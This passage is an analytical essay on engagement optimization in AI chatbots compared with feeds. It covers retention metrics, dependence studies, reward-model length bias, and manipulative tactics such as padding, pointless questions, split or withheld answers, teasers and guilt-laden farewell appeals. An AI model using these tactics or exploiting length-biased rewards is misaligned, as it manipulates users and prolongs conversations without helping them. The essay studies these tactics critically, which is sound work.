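The European Commission has reached preliminary findings against TikTok and Meta under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. In February it objected to TikTok's infinite scroll, which could put people into "autopilot mode" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). TikTok called the findings "categorically false". The Commission made similar objections to Facebook and Instagram in July. In November it turned to TikTok's recommender system. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* (European Commission) describes how interacting with videos about sadness or body image brings users more of the same.

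These rulings are compatible with the tiny effects on well-being found in ranking experiments because the two address different questions. The experiments compared one ranking with another, mostly across all users and for a few months. The courts considered whole products, including features such as autoplay, and their effects on young people over years. Judges and juries also weigh testimony and documents instead of running controlled trials, so their findings establish legal responsibility more firmly than the size of an effect.

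### How far the comparison with assistants holds

Rewarding a chatbot for getting another message is like rewarding a video for getting a click, and rewarding conversation length is like rewarding watch time. But assistants differ from feeds, so some of these lessons apply more strongly to them and others less.

A feed selects from what people have already made. When YouTube changed its target, creators had to work out what the system now favored and make new videos to suit it. An assistant writes its own replies, so training can make them better at holding users' attention without anyone setting out to write them that way. Optimization is therefore likely to exploit a flawed proxy at least as strongly in assistants as in feeds. Best-of-*N* selection is closest to a feed because it leaves the model unchanged and only chooses among its replies.

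Quality signals are harder to transfer to assistants. YouTube can have people evaluate a popular video once and use the score for millions of viewers. Most of an assistant's replies are for one person, so a model has to score each new one, and training can teach the assistant to exploit that model's errors. But an assistant's developer can train a bad habit out of it directly, while a platform can only demote a video and hope that creators respond.

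People who open a feed rarely say what they want from it, which is why YouTube has to ask them afterward. Someone who asks an assistant for a spreadsheet formula states a goal in the first message, and the developer can often test whether the formula works. The developer therefore has less reason to rely on engagement for such tasks. When people chat for company, there is no such goal to test, so the lessons from feeds are most relevant to social chatbots and to conversations that drift away from a task.

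Continuing a conversation also takes more effort than continuing to watch, because a feed can play the next video by itself but a user has to write another message. Writing it gives the user a chance to reflect and stop, which should lower *p* in the model of Kleinberg and colleagues. A hook that asks for only a "yes" can remove much of that protection. Workshop participants had found that high-effort actions, such as long comments, tended to be more valuable for retention than low-effort ones. This fits Pang and colleagues' results, in which selecting for long next messages improved preference most. A developer who uses continuation as a signal could therefore give less weight to one-word answers, though a long message may still be a complaint.

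Business incentives differ too, because every turn costs the company money to compute. Suppose a turn costs one cent. If advertising brings in three cents per turn, 100 extra turns earn the company $2, so it has an incentive to prolong conversations, much as a video site has to prolong viewing. If the user pays a flat subscription, the same turns lose the company $1, so it has a reason to solve problems quickly. If the customer pays per message or per token, longer conversations are profitable again.

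Subscriptions still give a company an incentive to keep people attached. If a renewal is worth $10 in profit the next month, 100 extra turns cover their cost if they raise the chance of renewal by ten percentage points. If it is worth $50 over the following months, two points are enough. A company that depends on subscriptions should therefore care less about conversation length and more about return visits, which may reflect habit as well as usefulness. If computation became cheaper, the company would also have less reason to limit conversation length.

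A better business model doesn't solve the measurement problem either. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a company that ignores profit and wants only to benefit its users still drives them to the point of quitting, because it treats session length as a measure of what they gain.

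## What return visits are evidence of

Return visits seem to avoid some of the problems with conversation length. A hook can prolong a session that has already served its purpose, but the user has to decide again the next day whether to open the product. By then they may also know whether, for example, a spreadsheet formula from the session worked. OpenAI's statement of August 4, 2025 rejects time spent and clicks as measures of ChatGPT's success, and says that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. But the company still tracks daily, weekly and monthly return visits, reasoning that people come back because they found ChatGPT useful.

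Some evidence supports this inference. When Facebook stopped giving weight to the quality of posts for some users, those users were less active two years later, so a worse product can eventually drive people away. But OpenAI had withdrawn a flattering version of GPT-4o that April, even though users returned to it more often. Some helpful conversations also give people no reason to come back soon. Two of the examples in OpenAI's statement are preparing for a difficult talk with a boss and understanding lab results. Someone who gets good help with either may not need the assistant again for months.

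### Other reasons to come back

The user with the spreadsheet might return the next day for any of the reasons below.

| Reason | What happened | What would be evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | The formula worked, and the user has a new task | The user still picks the assistant when an alternative is equally convenient |
| Habit | The user opens the assistant with every spreadsheet, without considering whether it will help | Use stays lower after a temporary interruption |
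| Dependence | The user has decided to stop chatting with the assistant at night but can't | Failed attempts to cut down, or a wish for enforced limits |
| Lock-in | The assistant holds the user's region names and a year of formulas, which are hard to move elsewhere | Users leave once they can take their data with them |
| Unfinished task | The formula gave the wrong total, and the user wants it fixed | The new session repeats the old request |

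A user can return for several reasons at once, and habit and lock-in aren't always bad for the user. *Digital addiction*, a policy brief by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026), points out that a habit may reflect learning or investment that benefits the person who has it. A user who has learned how to phrase requests gets more out of each visit. Memory saves the user from explaining the sales regions again, which makes the assistant both more useful and harder to leave. A return visit can't show whether the user values the memory or only wants to avoid starting over with a competitor.

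Unfinished tasks create the same problem as the Bing ranking bug, but over days instead of minutes. If the assistant's formula fails in the evening and the user comes back in the morning, the log records two sessions and a return visit. Bing's analysts treated more sessions per user as a good sign, but an assistant that leaves work half done can also raise sessions per user.

A user can also benefit and never come back. Someone who learns to write the formula, for example, may not need to ask again. *The AI Genie Phenomenon* (2026), a study of people who describe themselves as addicted to chatbots, quotes a user who deleted the app for good and replaced AI with "gratifying relationships". In Zhang and colleagues' second survey of Character.AI users, 108 of the 439 participants no longer used chatbots. All of these people lower a retention rate, whether they left bored, harmed or better off.

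The invented example below shows how these cases affect the evidence. An assistant has 1,000 new users and helps half of them.

| Version | Returning users among the 500 it helped | Returning users among the 500 it didn't help | Retention | Share of returning users it had helped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 300 | 200 | 50% | 60% |
| Makes stored work hard to move | 300 | 300 | 60% | 50% |
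| Teaches people to write formulas | 200 | 200 | 40% | 50% |

With the original version, learning that a user came back raises the chance that the assistant had helped them from 50% to 60%, which is weak evidence. With either of the other versions, a return visit doesn't change that chance. In an A/B test on retention, the version that traps people's work would win and the one that teaches them would lose, although all three help the same number of users.

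### Dependence, heavy use, reliance and attachment

Dependence is continued use that the user would on reflection reject, or that is hard to stop despite harm. Other kinds of involvement with an assistant can look similar in a log:

- **Heavy use** is simply a large amount of use. An analyst may build spreadsheets with an assistant for six hours a day and not miss it at weekends.
- **Reliance** means counting on the assistant for something. A manager who never learned to write formulas may need it for every sales report and be content with that.
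- **Attachment** is an emotional bond. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, report that outside testers of ChatGPT's more humanlike voice told it "I'll miss you" when the testing ended.
- **Dependence** is the problem described by a user in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026), who had repeatedly deleted their account and chats but was still unable to stop using ChatGPT.

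Of the reasons people return, only dependence implies that something is wrong, although the others can lead to it. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) cites research on video games in which intensely involved players did better psychologically than lonely people who played casually. It concludes that high usage alone can't explain how chatbots affect people.

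Questionnaires don't always separate attachment from dependence in the same way. Fang and colleagues' scale for "emotional dependence" covers distress at separation and a feeling of needing the chatbot, so it partly measures attachment. Their scale for "problematic use", which covers excessive and compulsive use with harmful consequences, is closer to dependence as defined here.

### Impulse and utility in the timing of visits

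Developers would like to separate good reasons for returning from bad ones without asking users. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, people open an app only if they expect to benefit, so a return visit is always a good sign. In *System-2 Recommenders*, a study from Meta's research laboratory, Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024) allow impulse to bring people back too. They assume that impulse fades quickly while the effect of a useful visit lasts, so the timing of later visits should distinguish the two kinds of return.

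Their model is a Hawkes process, in which every event temporarily raises the chance of another. Seismologists use the same kind of model for earthquakes. For a given user,

rate of visits at time *t* = μ + Σ [*a*₁β₁e^(−β₁(*t* − *s*)) + *a*₂β₂e^(−β₂(*t* − *s*))], summed over every earlier visit, at time *s*.

μ is the rate at which the user would visit anyway. Each earlier visit triggers an average of *a*₁ further visits through impulse and *a*₂ through utility (lasting value to the user). Both numbers depend on how well the content of that visit matched the user's impulsive and reflective preferences. The impulse effect fades at rate β₁, which is faster than the rate β₂ at which the utility effect fades.

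The table compares two invented visits. It uses the fading rates from Agarwal and colleagues' simulations, β₁ = 4 and β₂ = 1, and measures time in days.

| Earlier visit | *a*₁ | *a*₂ | Added visits per day, at once | After one day | After two days | Total further visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly impulsive | 0.4 | 0.1 | 1.70 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| Mostly useful | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.5 |

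Both visits trigger the same number of further visits, so a simple count wouldn't distinguish them. But the impulsive visit has the stronger pull for about the first 11 hours, and the useful one does after that. Agarwal and colleagues prove that, with enough data, a standard statistical method can recover the user's two sets of preferences from such differences in timing. A platform could then recommend items based on the reflective preferences alone.

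The proof requires the following:

- The platform knows the relevant features of every item, and these features affect return visits in a specified way.
- What the user sees doesn't depend on when they visited before.
- The content varies enough to reveal the effect of every feature, but for at least one stretch of time it would have been the same whenever the user arrived.
- Impulse and utility fade at different rates.

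An assistant would usually violate the second condition, because its replies depend on what the user asks, and users often ask about something from an earlier visit. The last condition matters too, because when Agarwal and colleagues made both effects fade at the same rate in a simulation, their estimates of the user's preferences had very large errors.

Agarwal and colleagues tested the method only on synthetic data that their own model had generated. In the simulation, recommending by estimated utility achieved the highest utility possible, while recommending by engagement achieved little more than half of that, even when impulse and utility conflicted only slightly. One test used 1,024 samples of 1,000 visits each, all for a single simulated user. A real person who visited ten times a day would need about 280 years to produce that much data. They suggest pooling data from people who behave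 alike, but those people may still have different reasons for returning.

The method separates a fast effect from a slow one mathematically, but it only assumes that the slow one reflects utility. Habit, dependence and lock-in can all last for months, so the method could count them as benefits. It could also classify a visit as impulsive when the user came back within the hour for a good reason, such as finishing a task. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that they don't model long-term addictive behavior. They also warn that a platform could raise its number of daily active users by triggering impulsive visits.

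### Habit and self-control on phones

An experiment can test for habit more directly by interrupting use and checking whether it recovers. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) describes an experiment of this kind, run in 2020 with about 2,000 American adults. An app on their phones recorded the time they spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

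The researchers paid a randomly chosen group $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. This group spent 56 fewer minutes a day on the apps than the control group, or 39% less. After the payments ended, they still spent 19 fewer minutes a day for the next three weeks and 12 fewer for the three weeks after that. Some of people's ordinary use therefore came from their earlier use.

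To test for self-control problems, Allcott and colleagues let another randomly chosen group set optional daily time limits on their apps. 78% of the group set limits that restricted their use and kept them until the final weeks. Time on the apps fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. On average, participants would give up $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks, which suggests that they expected to use the apps more than they wanted to.

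Allcott and colleagues combined these results with an economic model to estimate that self-control problems, amplified by habit, caused 31% of the time people spent on the apps, or 48 minutes a day. This estimate depends on the model's assumptions about how demand responds and how habits fade. The participants were also volunteers at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, and the surveys guided them through setting their limits.

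Participants varied widely around that average. Self-control problems accounted for less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of them and more than 100 minutes for 13%. Even people who overuse a product can gain a lot from it. In their brief, Allcott and colleagues put the cost of overuse to American social media users at about $20 billion a year, while estimates of what a single platform is worth to its users range from $50 billion to over $300 billion. So the same person may return partly because a product is useful and partly because it is hard to resist, and a retention figure can't separate the two.

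The experiment measured minutes, not return visits. Someone who opened the apps every day but closed them sooner would have used them less and still counted as retained. The percentages also don't carry over to assistants, which people often use for work and which require them to write something. By contrast, the brief's definition of an addictive feature applies to any product. A feature is addictive if people choosing in advance would rather not have it, even though they use it in the moment. Learning whether they would requires asking them or offering them limits.

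### The OpenAI and MIT studies

Researchers at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran the best-known studies of heavy ChatGPT use. Fang and colleagues describe a trial in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned them to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged 27.7.

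After adjusting for earlier scores, participants who spent more time with the chatbot were lonelier at the end of the study, socialized less with other people, and scored higher on emotional dependence and problematic use. The link with emotional dependence was the strongest, with a coefficient of 0.10, compared with 0.03 for loneliness.

The trial can't show that the extra time caused these outcomes, because participants chose how long to talk. A person whose partner moved out in the second week might have become lonelier and talked to ChatGPT more as a result. Adjusting for loneliness at the start would not remove this effect. The first measurements of dependence and problematic use came after a week of chatting, so the results leave out any change during that week. The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot, so it couldn't measure the effect of using one.

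The random assignments are better evidence about the design of the chatbot. People assigned the engaging voice spent 6.2 minutes a day with it, compared with 4.4 for text. Yet for a given amount of time, they scored lower on emotional dependence than text users. The dependence comparison is hard to interpret because the voice changed how long people talked, so those who spent ten minutes on text may have differed from those who spent ten minutes on voice. Still, it suggests that a design can increase use without increasing dependence by as much.

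The trial is even weaker evidence about return visits, because the instructions required everyone to come back every day.

For the companion study, Phang and colleagues surveyed 4,076 ChatGPT users: 1,743 "power users" of its voice mode and 2,333 from a random sample of people who used that mode. Power users were slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend and to feel distress if its voice or personality changed, but only a minority of either group saw it as a friend. These differences may be unrepresentative, because the survey was an optional pop-up on the website, while voice mode was at first available only on phones. People counted as power users if they were among the 1,000 heaviest users on even one day, so the category doesn't measure retention. The survey also missed people who had stopped using ChatGPT.

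Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the study gave the safety researchers the idea of prompting people in very long sessions to take a break. According to three employees, some people at OpenAI thought the study was too small and not rigorously designed, and the company didn't act on the idea until months later. OpenAI announced the reminders in its August statement. The example shown asks whether this is a good time for a break and has two buttons, "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful", so there is no button for a user who wants to stop because the conversation was unhelpful.

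### Wanting without liking

People can want something more even as they enjoy it less. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) tests whether this happens with AI companions. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues adjusted a language model's internal activity to make it more or less "relationship-seeking". At higher settings, it joked, claimed to have feelings and showed more interest in the user. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to different settings and had them talk to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had only one conversation and answered questions again a month later.

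At first, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones, on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth session, this lead had shrunk to 4 points. But people with the relationship-seeking versions reported more sadness when conversations ended, by 6 points on average, and the difference grew over the month. At the end, they were also about 6 points more interested in seeking AI companionship in the future. The relationship-seeking versions had no detectable benefit for emotional or social health compared with the colder ones.

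Kirk and colleagues used the sadness as their measure of wanting, and sorted participants by whether their wanting and liking had risen or fallen. For 23.0%, wanting rose while liking fell, a pattern they regard as a sign of developing dependency. That is less than the 28% or so expected if the two changes were unrelated, since wanting rose for 68% of all participants and liking fell for 41%. The comparison between the randomly assigned groups is more informative. About one more person showed the pattern for every 23 who used a relationship-seeking version instead of a colder one. Among people who discussed emotional topics with a relationship-seeking version, about one more in every 11 showed it than among people who discussed politics with a colder version.

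Much of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when participants were about to lose access, and sadness about losing access doesn't show that they were unable to stop. The study does show that a warmer chatbot can make people intend to seek more companionship from AI. But because the sessions were scheduled, it doesn't show that people would return more often by choice.

Kirk and colleagues also gave some participants a model that could draw on their earlier conversations. People noticed the memory, but it had little effect on how much they liked the model or how attached they became. This doesn't rule out lock-in, because participants had no work stored in the system and no competing assistant to switch to.

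### Two weeks without an assistant

*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that took the opposite approach, removing AI from people who already used it. The researchers recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, mostly for productivity, and randomly assigned them to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 web addresses of AI services, and the researchers checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices.

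Over the two weeks, the group that abstained longer became less lonely than the other group by 0.10 standard deviations, a small effect. They also met more people in person. Some said they asked friends, relatives or colleagues questions they would otherwise have asked an assistant. Their emotional state and broader well-being did not detectably improve.

How much time people had spent with AI each day made no difference to the effect of abstaining on loneliness, but people with older ChatGPT accounts benefited more. These users score highest on a retention measure. The researchers didn't randomize account age, so longtime users may differ in other ways, such as how much they enjoy solitary work. Still, the result shows that long retention can accompany social harm that the user may not notice.

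The trial also tested habit, with mixed results. Two weeks after the ban ended, the group that had abstained for longer reported spending 0.43 standard deviations less time with AI than the other group. But the logs of the 326 participants who shared their ChatGPT data showed no significant difference in messages, sessions or time. Participants may have misjudged their use or cut back on other assistants the logs didn't cover. Unlike the phone experiment, the trial therefore doesn't establish that an interruption reduces later use.

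More people dropped out of the one-day group (26%) than the two-week group (14%), and about a fifth of those who completed the two weeks broke the ban. The researchers adjusted for the dropouts, but participants knew which group they were in. People who expect a break from technology to improve their social lives may report that it did. The trial also accepted only people who would give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded many of those who valued it most or found it hardest to stop. Time spent working didn't change, but Zhao and colleagues didn't report how much work participants finished, so it is unknown how much useful help participants gave up by avoiding AI.

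## Padding, extra questions and withheld answers

An assistant can earn a reward for length without helping the user, by writing more or getting the user to write more. It can write a longer reply, ask a question whose answer would not change the reply, or split an answer over several turns. Each behavior also has a useful version that can produce the same counts. The table shows both versions for the user who wants a formula that adds up sales by region.

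| Behavior | Unhelpful version | Useful twin | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer reply | The formula comes with a history of spreadsheets and a summary of the reply | The formula comes with a warning that it skips misspelled region names | Delete the extra text. Does the user lose anything they need? |
| Extra question | The assistant asks what industry the user works in, then gives the same formula it would have given anyway | The assistant asks whether to subtract returned goods | Write the reply to each possible answer. Do the replies differ in a way that matters? |
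| Split answer | The assistant gives one piece of the formula per turn | The assistant gives one step at a time because the user wants to practice | Could the assistant have given the whole answer at once, and would the user have preferred that? |

### Long replies and many turns

Rewarding long replies can conflict with rewarding many turns. Suppose a complete explanation of a formula takes 300 words. An assistant that gives it all at once writes one 300-word reply. If it splits the explanation over five turns, the average reply is only 60 words.

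Splitting the answer can raise conversation length even if many users give up. Suppose 90% of users ask for the next part each time, and everyone leaves once they have the whole answer. The average conversation then has 1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + 0.9⁴ ≈ 4.1 turns, but only 0.9⁴ ≈ 66% of users get the complete formula. A developer who compared the two versions by conversation length would still choose the split one.

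Extra questions can also keep users in the conversation. When users ask for a formula, most will answer a question first because they still need the formula, but many will leave if they get a working one immediately. A reward model trained on whether users continue can therefore learn to favor questions even when the assistant doesn't need the answers. When Pang and colleagues used this signal to select chatbot replies, the chatbot asked for information more often.

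Longer replies have a less predictable effect on the number of turns, because they give the user more to ask about but can also answer follow-up questions in advance. Padding within a reply is more likely when the reward favors long text, which can happen even without an engagement term.

### Length bias in preference training

Developers often train a reward model on comparisons in which a person or another model chose the better of two replies. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) studied how reinforcement learning with such reward models affects reply length. They used human judgments of answers to general questions, votes on technical answers, and automatically generated preferences between conversational replies. Reinforcement learning lengthened the average reply from 100 to 230 tokens for general questions, from 203 to 257 for technical ones and from 59 to 94 for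 conversations.

The reward rose too, but much of the increase came from longer replies. When the researchers compared only replies of similar length from before and after training, 2% of the gain in reward remained for general questions, 27% for conversations and 53% for technical questions.

They then replaced the reward model with a score that depended only on how close a reply came to a target length. On general questions, the resulting model beat the starting model in 56% of comparisons, against 58% for ordinary training. On conversations, the figures were 64% and 63%. Language models judged these comparisons and may have preferred longer replies. However, length-only training evidently changed something besides length, because picking the longest of eight replies from the starting model won only 48% of comparisons on general questions, even though those replies were longer than the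 ones from length-only training.

Singhal and colleagues traced the bias mainly to the reward models. The preference data favored longer replies only slightly, but scores from the reward model for general questions had a correlation of 0.72 with length. Balancing the data by length removed the correlation but cut the model's accuracy from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing.

None of this training rewarded additional turns or return visits, so a padded reply doesn't prove that its developer rewarded engagement. Meta's reward models also came to favor wordy answers, because users often gave a thumbs-up only to the final answer.

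By 2026, reward models no longer all had the same length bias. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them on school math problems. Each problem had an incorrect answer, a correct answer of similar length (171 words on average) and a verbose version of the correct answer (477 words). A reward model with no length bias would prefer the correct answer to the incorrect one equally often whether the correct answer was concise or verbose. An older model chose the concise correct answer over the incorrect one no more often than chance, but usually chose the verbose correct answer. The developers of several newer models had curated the training data to remove a preference for verbosity, but this overcorrected, and those models were more likely to reject a correct answer if it was verbose.

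Reinforcement learning can lengthen replies even when a program, rather than a reward model, checks the answers. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (Li, Lou and colleagues, 2026) reports that models learn to write very long reasoning for small gains in the chance of a correct answer. On one set of competition math problems, a model with ordinary training scored 41.0 and used 12,885 tokens per answer. Training with a 4,000-token limit reduced the answer length to 3,419 tokens but also lowered the score to 32.5.

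Subtracting a penalty for length has a different weakness, because a model can raise its reward by giving short, useless answers. Li and colleagues instead used

adjusted reward = *R* / (1 + α × reply length / average reply length),

where *R* is the original reward, α sets the strength of the adjustment, and the average covers several replies to the same prompt. A wrong answer with *R* = 0 earns nothing however short it is. This method scored 44.0 on the same problems with 8,760 tokens per answer.

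A length penalty can also replace one bias with another. In *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026), a penalty shortened a small model's replies as intended, but the model also expressed more confidence and answered open-ended trivia questions less accurately. Neither change occurred when the researchers repeated the training without the penalty. They also reviewed 30 published works on removing such biases and found that none reported enough evidence to show that a bias had been removed rather than replaced by another. If an assistant were also rewarded for the number of turns, a penalty on long replies might lead it to split its answers across several turns. This is speculation, since the researchers studied only single replies.

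Developers can measure padding directly. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) uses 304 prompts for which a brief answer is ideal and counts how many characters each reply has beyond a minimal sufficient answer. For the spreadsheet request, that minimum might be the formula and a sentence on where to put it. The minimum must be chosen well, or useful text such as the warning about misspelled regions would count as padding.

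User complaints are a less reliable measure. Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *The Siren Song of LLMs*, showed 34 people pairs of chatbot replies, one manipulative and one neutral. One tactic was "interaction padding", which covers needless verbosity and excessive follow-up questions. Participants often missed subtle tactics such as verbosity, or accepted them as normal chatbot behavior. All participants were aged 18 to 29 and used chatbots regularly, so other people might react differently.

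### Reply length and retention in role-playing

Longer replies may also bring people back. In *Unveiling the Secrets of Engaging Conversations*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2024) analyzed A/B tests on a platform where users role-play with fictional characters. They selected 53 pairs of models in which one had higher retention on at least six of seven days. Each model had at least 140 new users a day. They compared sampled conversations from each pair on nine features.

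The average length of a character's replies had the strongest association with retention. Characters averaged 62 words per message, compared with 11 for users, and some of the models with better retention averaged more than 100. Descriptions of actions and surroundings, expressions of personal feeling, consistency of personality and even repetition were also associated with higher retention. Empathy and factual consistency had no significant association with it.

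These long replies aren't necessarily padding. Zhang and colleagues suggest that users want the character to act as a storyteller and supply details, whereas someone who needs a spreadsheet formula usually doesn't. They also note that longer replies can convey the same information in fewer turns, so a model could improve retention while shortening conversations.

The study can't show that length itself brought users back. The models differed in their underlying language models and training, so the better ones may also have written more. The researchers examined each feature separately, but describing a scene adds words, so the effects of length and storytelling are hard to tell apart. Two equally good models would meet the six-day criterion by chance in 12.5% of tests, so some pairs may not reflect a real difference in retention.

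Retention also had no significant association with "proactivity", which included asking for clarification, asking about preferences and steering the conversation. The measure combined all three, so less useful questions could have masked a benefit from useful clarifying questions.

### When a question is worth asking

As with the confirming question in the timetable example, an assistant should ask only if the likely improvement in the result outweighs the trouble of answering. Asking is less worthwhile if the user can easily correct a wrong guess. Suppose half of users want a sales formula to subtract returned goods and half don't. A correct formula is worth 10 points, a wrong one is worth nothing, and each question or correction takes away 1 point. Asking scores 9. Guessing averages only 5 if the user can't correct a mistake, but 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 9 = 9.5 if they can. However, users may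 not notice the mistake, because a total that includes returned goods can look plausible.

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, built an assistant that makes this comparison before each reply. It generates several guesses about what the user wants, simulates how the user would answer a question under each guess, and estimates how much the answer would improve the result. In a test of planning household tasks, it satisfied 56 to 59% of users' preferences, while an assistant trained to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. It also did better than an assistant that always asked. Language models played the users, so the burden of reading and answering questions was assumed rather than measured.

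An assistant that looks only one question ahead can undervalue some questions. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) notes that an answer may be useful because it makes a later question worth asking. Learning that the sales figures come from several files might not change the formula, but it would give the assistant a reason to ask whether the regions are spelled the same way in each file.

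Users' satisfaction is a poor substitute for the test. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people used an assistant for everyday decisions such as choosing an apartment. Half answered two clarifying questions before each recommendation. Each person saw three recommendations, two of which broke a stated requirement, such as a budget or a deadline. People who had answered questions were more satisfied and felt better understood, but they spent less time checking the recommendations and accepted more of them unchanged, including wrong ones. They were especially likely to accept an error when a question had covered that part of the decision.

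The clarifying questions also led to fewer follow-up requests, so a question that adds a turn at the start may remove one later. The researchers chose questions whose answers mattered, and the recommendations reflected those answers. The experiment did not test pointless questions, but it shows that even useful ones can make people less careful.

### Evidence on withheld answers

There is no direct evidence that engagement training has taught a deployed assistant to withhold answers deliberately. The reward for withholding them is easy to calculate, as in the five-part formula, but the calculation shows only that training could favor it.

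Withholding is also hard to recognize in a log, because an incomplete answer may be a mistake. A developer could start a new conversation with the same model and ask for the complete answer in one reply. If the model gives it, inability doesn't explain why the original answer was spread over several replies, but the user may have preferred to go step by step.

Ordinary models don't seem to withhold answers by default. *Asking Forever* (Coalson, Fang and Hong, 2026) tested four open models on general requests and school math problems, with another language model playing the user and judging when the request had been fully answered. The unmodified models needed only 1.0 to 1.1 turns on average. The researchers could also alter models so that they kept asking for clarification for most of a ten-turn conversation. But they didn't train the models on engagement, so the tests provide little evidence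 about products whose developers select for engagement.

*EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring the behavior in commercial models. It tested 26 models on messages drawn or adapted from real ChatGPT conversations and checked for "engagement hooks", among other things. This category covers any tactic that prolongs a conversation, encourages return visits or fosters emotional dependency beyond what the user asked for, so its violation rate doesn't measure how often models withhold answers. The messages were also mostly casual or personal chat, which gives a model fewer chances to withhold part of a solution than a spreadsheet problem would.

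### Teaching less per session

An assistant could also bring users back by teaching them less in each session. A/B tests can spread habits that nobody trained for, and by one argument this might be one of them. Making a model more helpful is hard, so some updates that raise retention will do so in other ways. A model that acquires one unhelpful habit may then develop related ones, such as teaching less.

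In the spreadsheet example, the assistant would write a new formula every month without explaining how to adapt the old one. The user might be satisfied with each session.

The argument's author concedes that A/B tests have little optimization power, since companies use each one only to decide whether to release an update. The author doesn't think these tests have played a major role in shaping models so far, but says this could change as companies run more of them. The argument's last step is also uncertain, since an assistant that teaches badly may lose users to a better one.

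No direct evidence shows that A/B testing has made an assistant teach less. An assistant giving a formula with only a short explanation wouldn't be enough evidence, because many people want only the formula. A better test would take people who want to learn, randomly assign them to different versions of the assistant, and ask them a week later to write a similar formula without help. If the versions that retained more users consistently left people less able to do this, that would give some support to the argument that A/B testing can reduce teaching.

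## Hooks that keep a chat session open

A hook is a phrase, usually at the end of a reply, that gives the user a reason to write again. Unlike padding, it can be as short as one sentence, and the answer before it may be complete. The table shows four kinds that could follow the sales formula.

| Kind | Example | Why the user might reply |
|---|---|---|
| Offer | "Would you like me to add a monthly breakdown?" | The user wants the breakdown |
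| Teaser | "One common mistake makes formulas like this useless." | The user wants to know what the mistake is |
| Question to the user | "What got you into sales?" | The user enjoys the topic, or feels rude ignoring a question |
| Farewell appeal | "Going so soon? I'll be lonely." | The user feels guilty, polite or annoyed |

Offers and questions can be useful, but a farewell appeal is harder to defend because the user has just said they want to stop. Huang and colleagues' category of "engagement hooks" also includes reminders that the chatbot is always available and more warmth than the request called for.

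### The curiosity gap and the Zeigarnik effect

Teasers are supposed to work through the curiosity gap, the difference between what people know and what a phrase has made them want to know. *The Demand for, and Avoidance of, Information* (Golman, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2021) describes curiosity as a desire to answer specific questions that capture attention. It treats this desire as separate from the practical value of information, so people can want an answer that won't help them decide anything. It also argues that people avoid information they don't like thinking about. If so, a teaser should work best when it raises a specific question whose answer people won't mind thinking about.

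Much of the research on curiosity gaps concerns headlines that withhold an article's main point. *When curiosity gaps backfire* (Aubin Le Quéré and Matias, 2025) reports that laboratory and field experiments have disagreed about whether such headlines attract more readers than plain summaries. In the laboratory part of *The curiosity effect*, people expected clearer information from summary headlines, and so anticipated more engagement with them than with some curiosity headlines. Upworthy, a website that became famous for curiosity headlines in the early 2010s, describes their success as great but brief. A vague hint therefore doesn't reliably beat a plain description. Teasers may work better in chat, because the user sees one teaser instead of choosing among many headlines, and can satisfy their curiosity by typing "yes".

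Hooks that leave something unfinished, sometimes called open loops, are also said to work because of the Zeigarnik effect. Named after the psychologist Bluma Zeigarnik, this is the claim that people remember unfinished tasks better than finished ones. In *Interruption, recall and resumption*, Ghibellini and Meier combined the results of many studies and found no such memory advantage. They did find that people generally tend to resume interrupted tasks, which is known as the Ovsiankina effect.

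An open loop may therefore make people want to finish something, but there is little reason to think they will still remember it the next day. Even the tendency to resume applies only loosely to teasers, because participants in the studies had already started the tasks when they were interrupted. The tendency is more relevant to an answer split over several turns than to a hint about a subject the user never raised.

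### ChatGPT's follow-up questions and teasers

Users were complaining about ChatGPT's closing questions in 2025. In *Feedback on Forced Follow-Up Prompts in ChatGPT*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a daily user called them artificial and asked for a way to remove the questions themselves, not just the suggestions in the interface. That September, Lila Shroff called the wider trend "chatbait" in The Atlantic. In a passage quoted in NextDraft's *All Talk and No Trousers*, she reports that chatbots ended their messages with prodding questions, including when she asked for headache tips. After she looked at the profiles of 20 AI characters on Instagram, all of them messaged her first.

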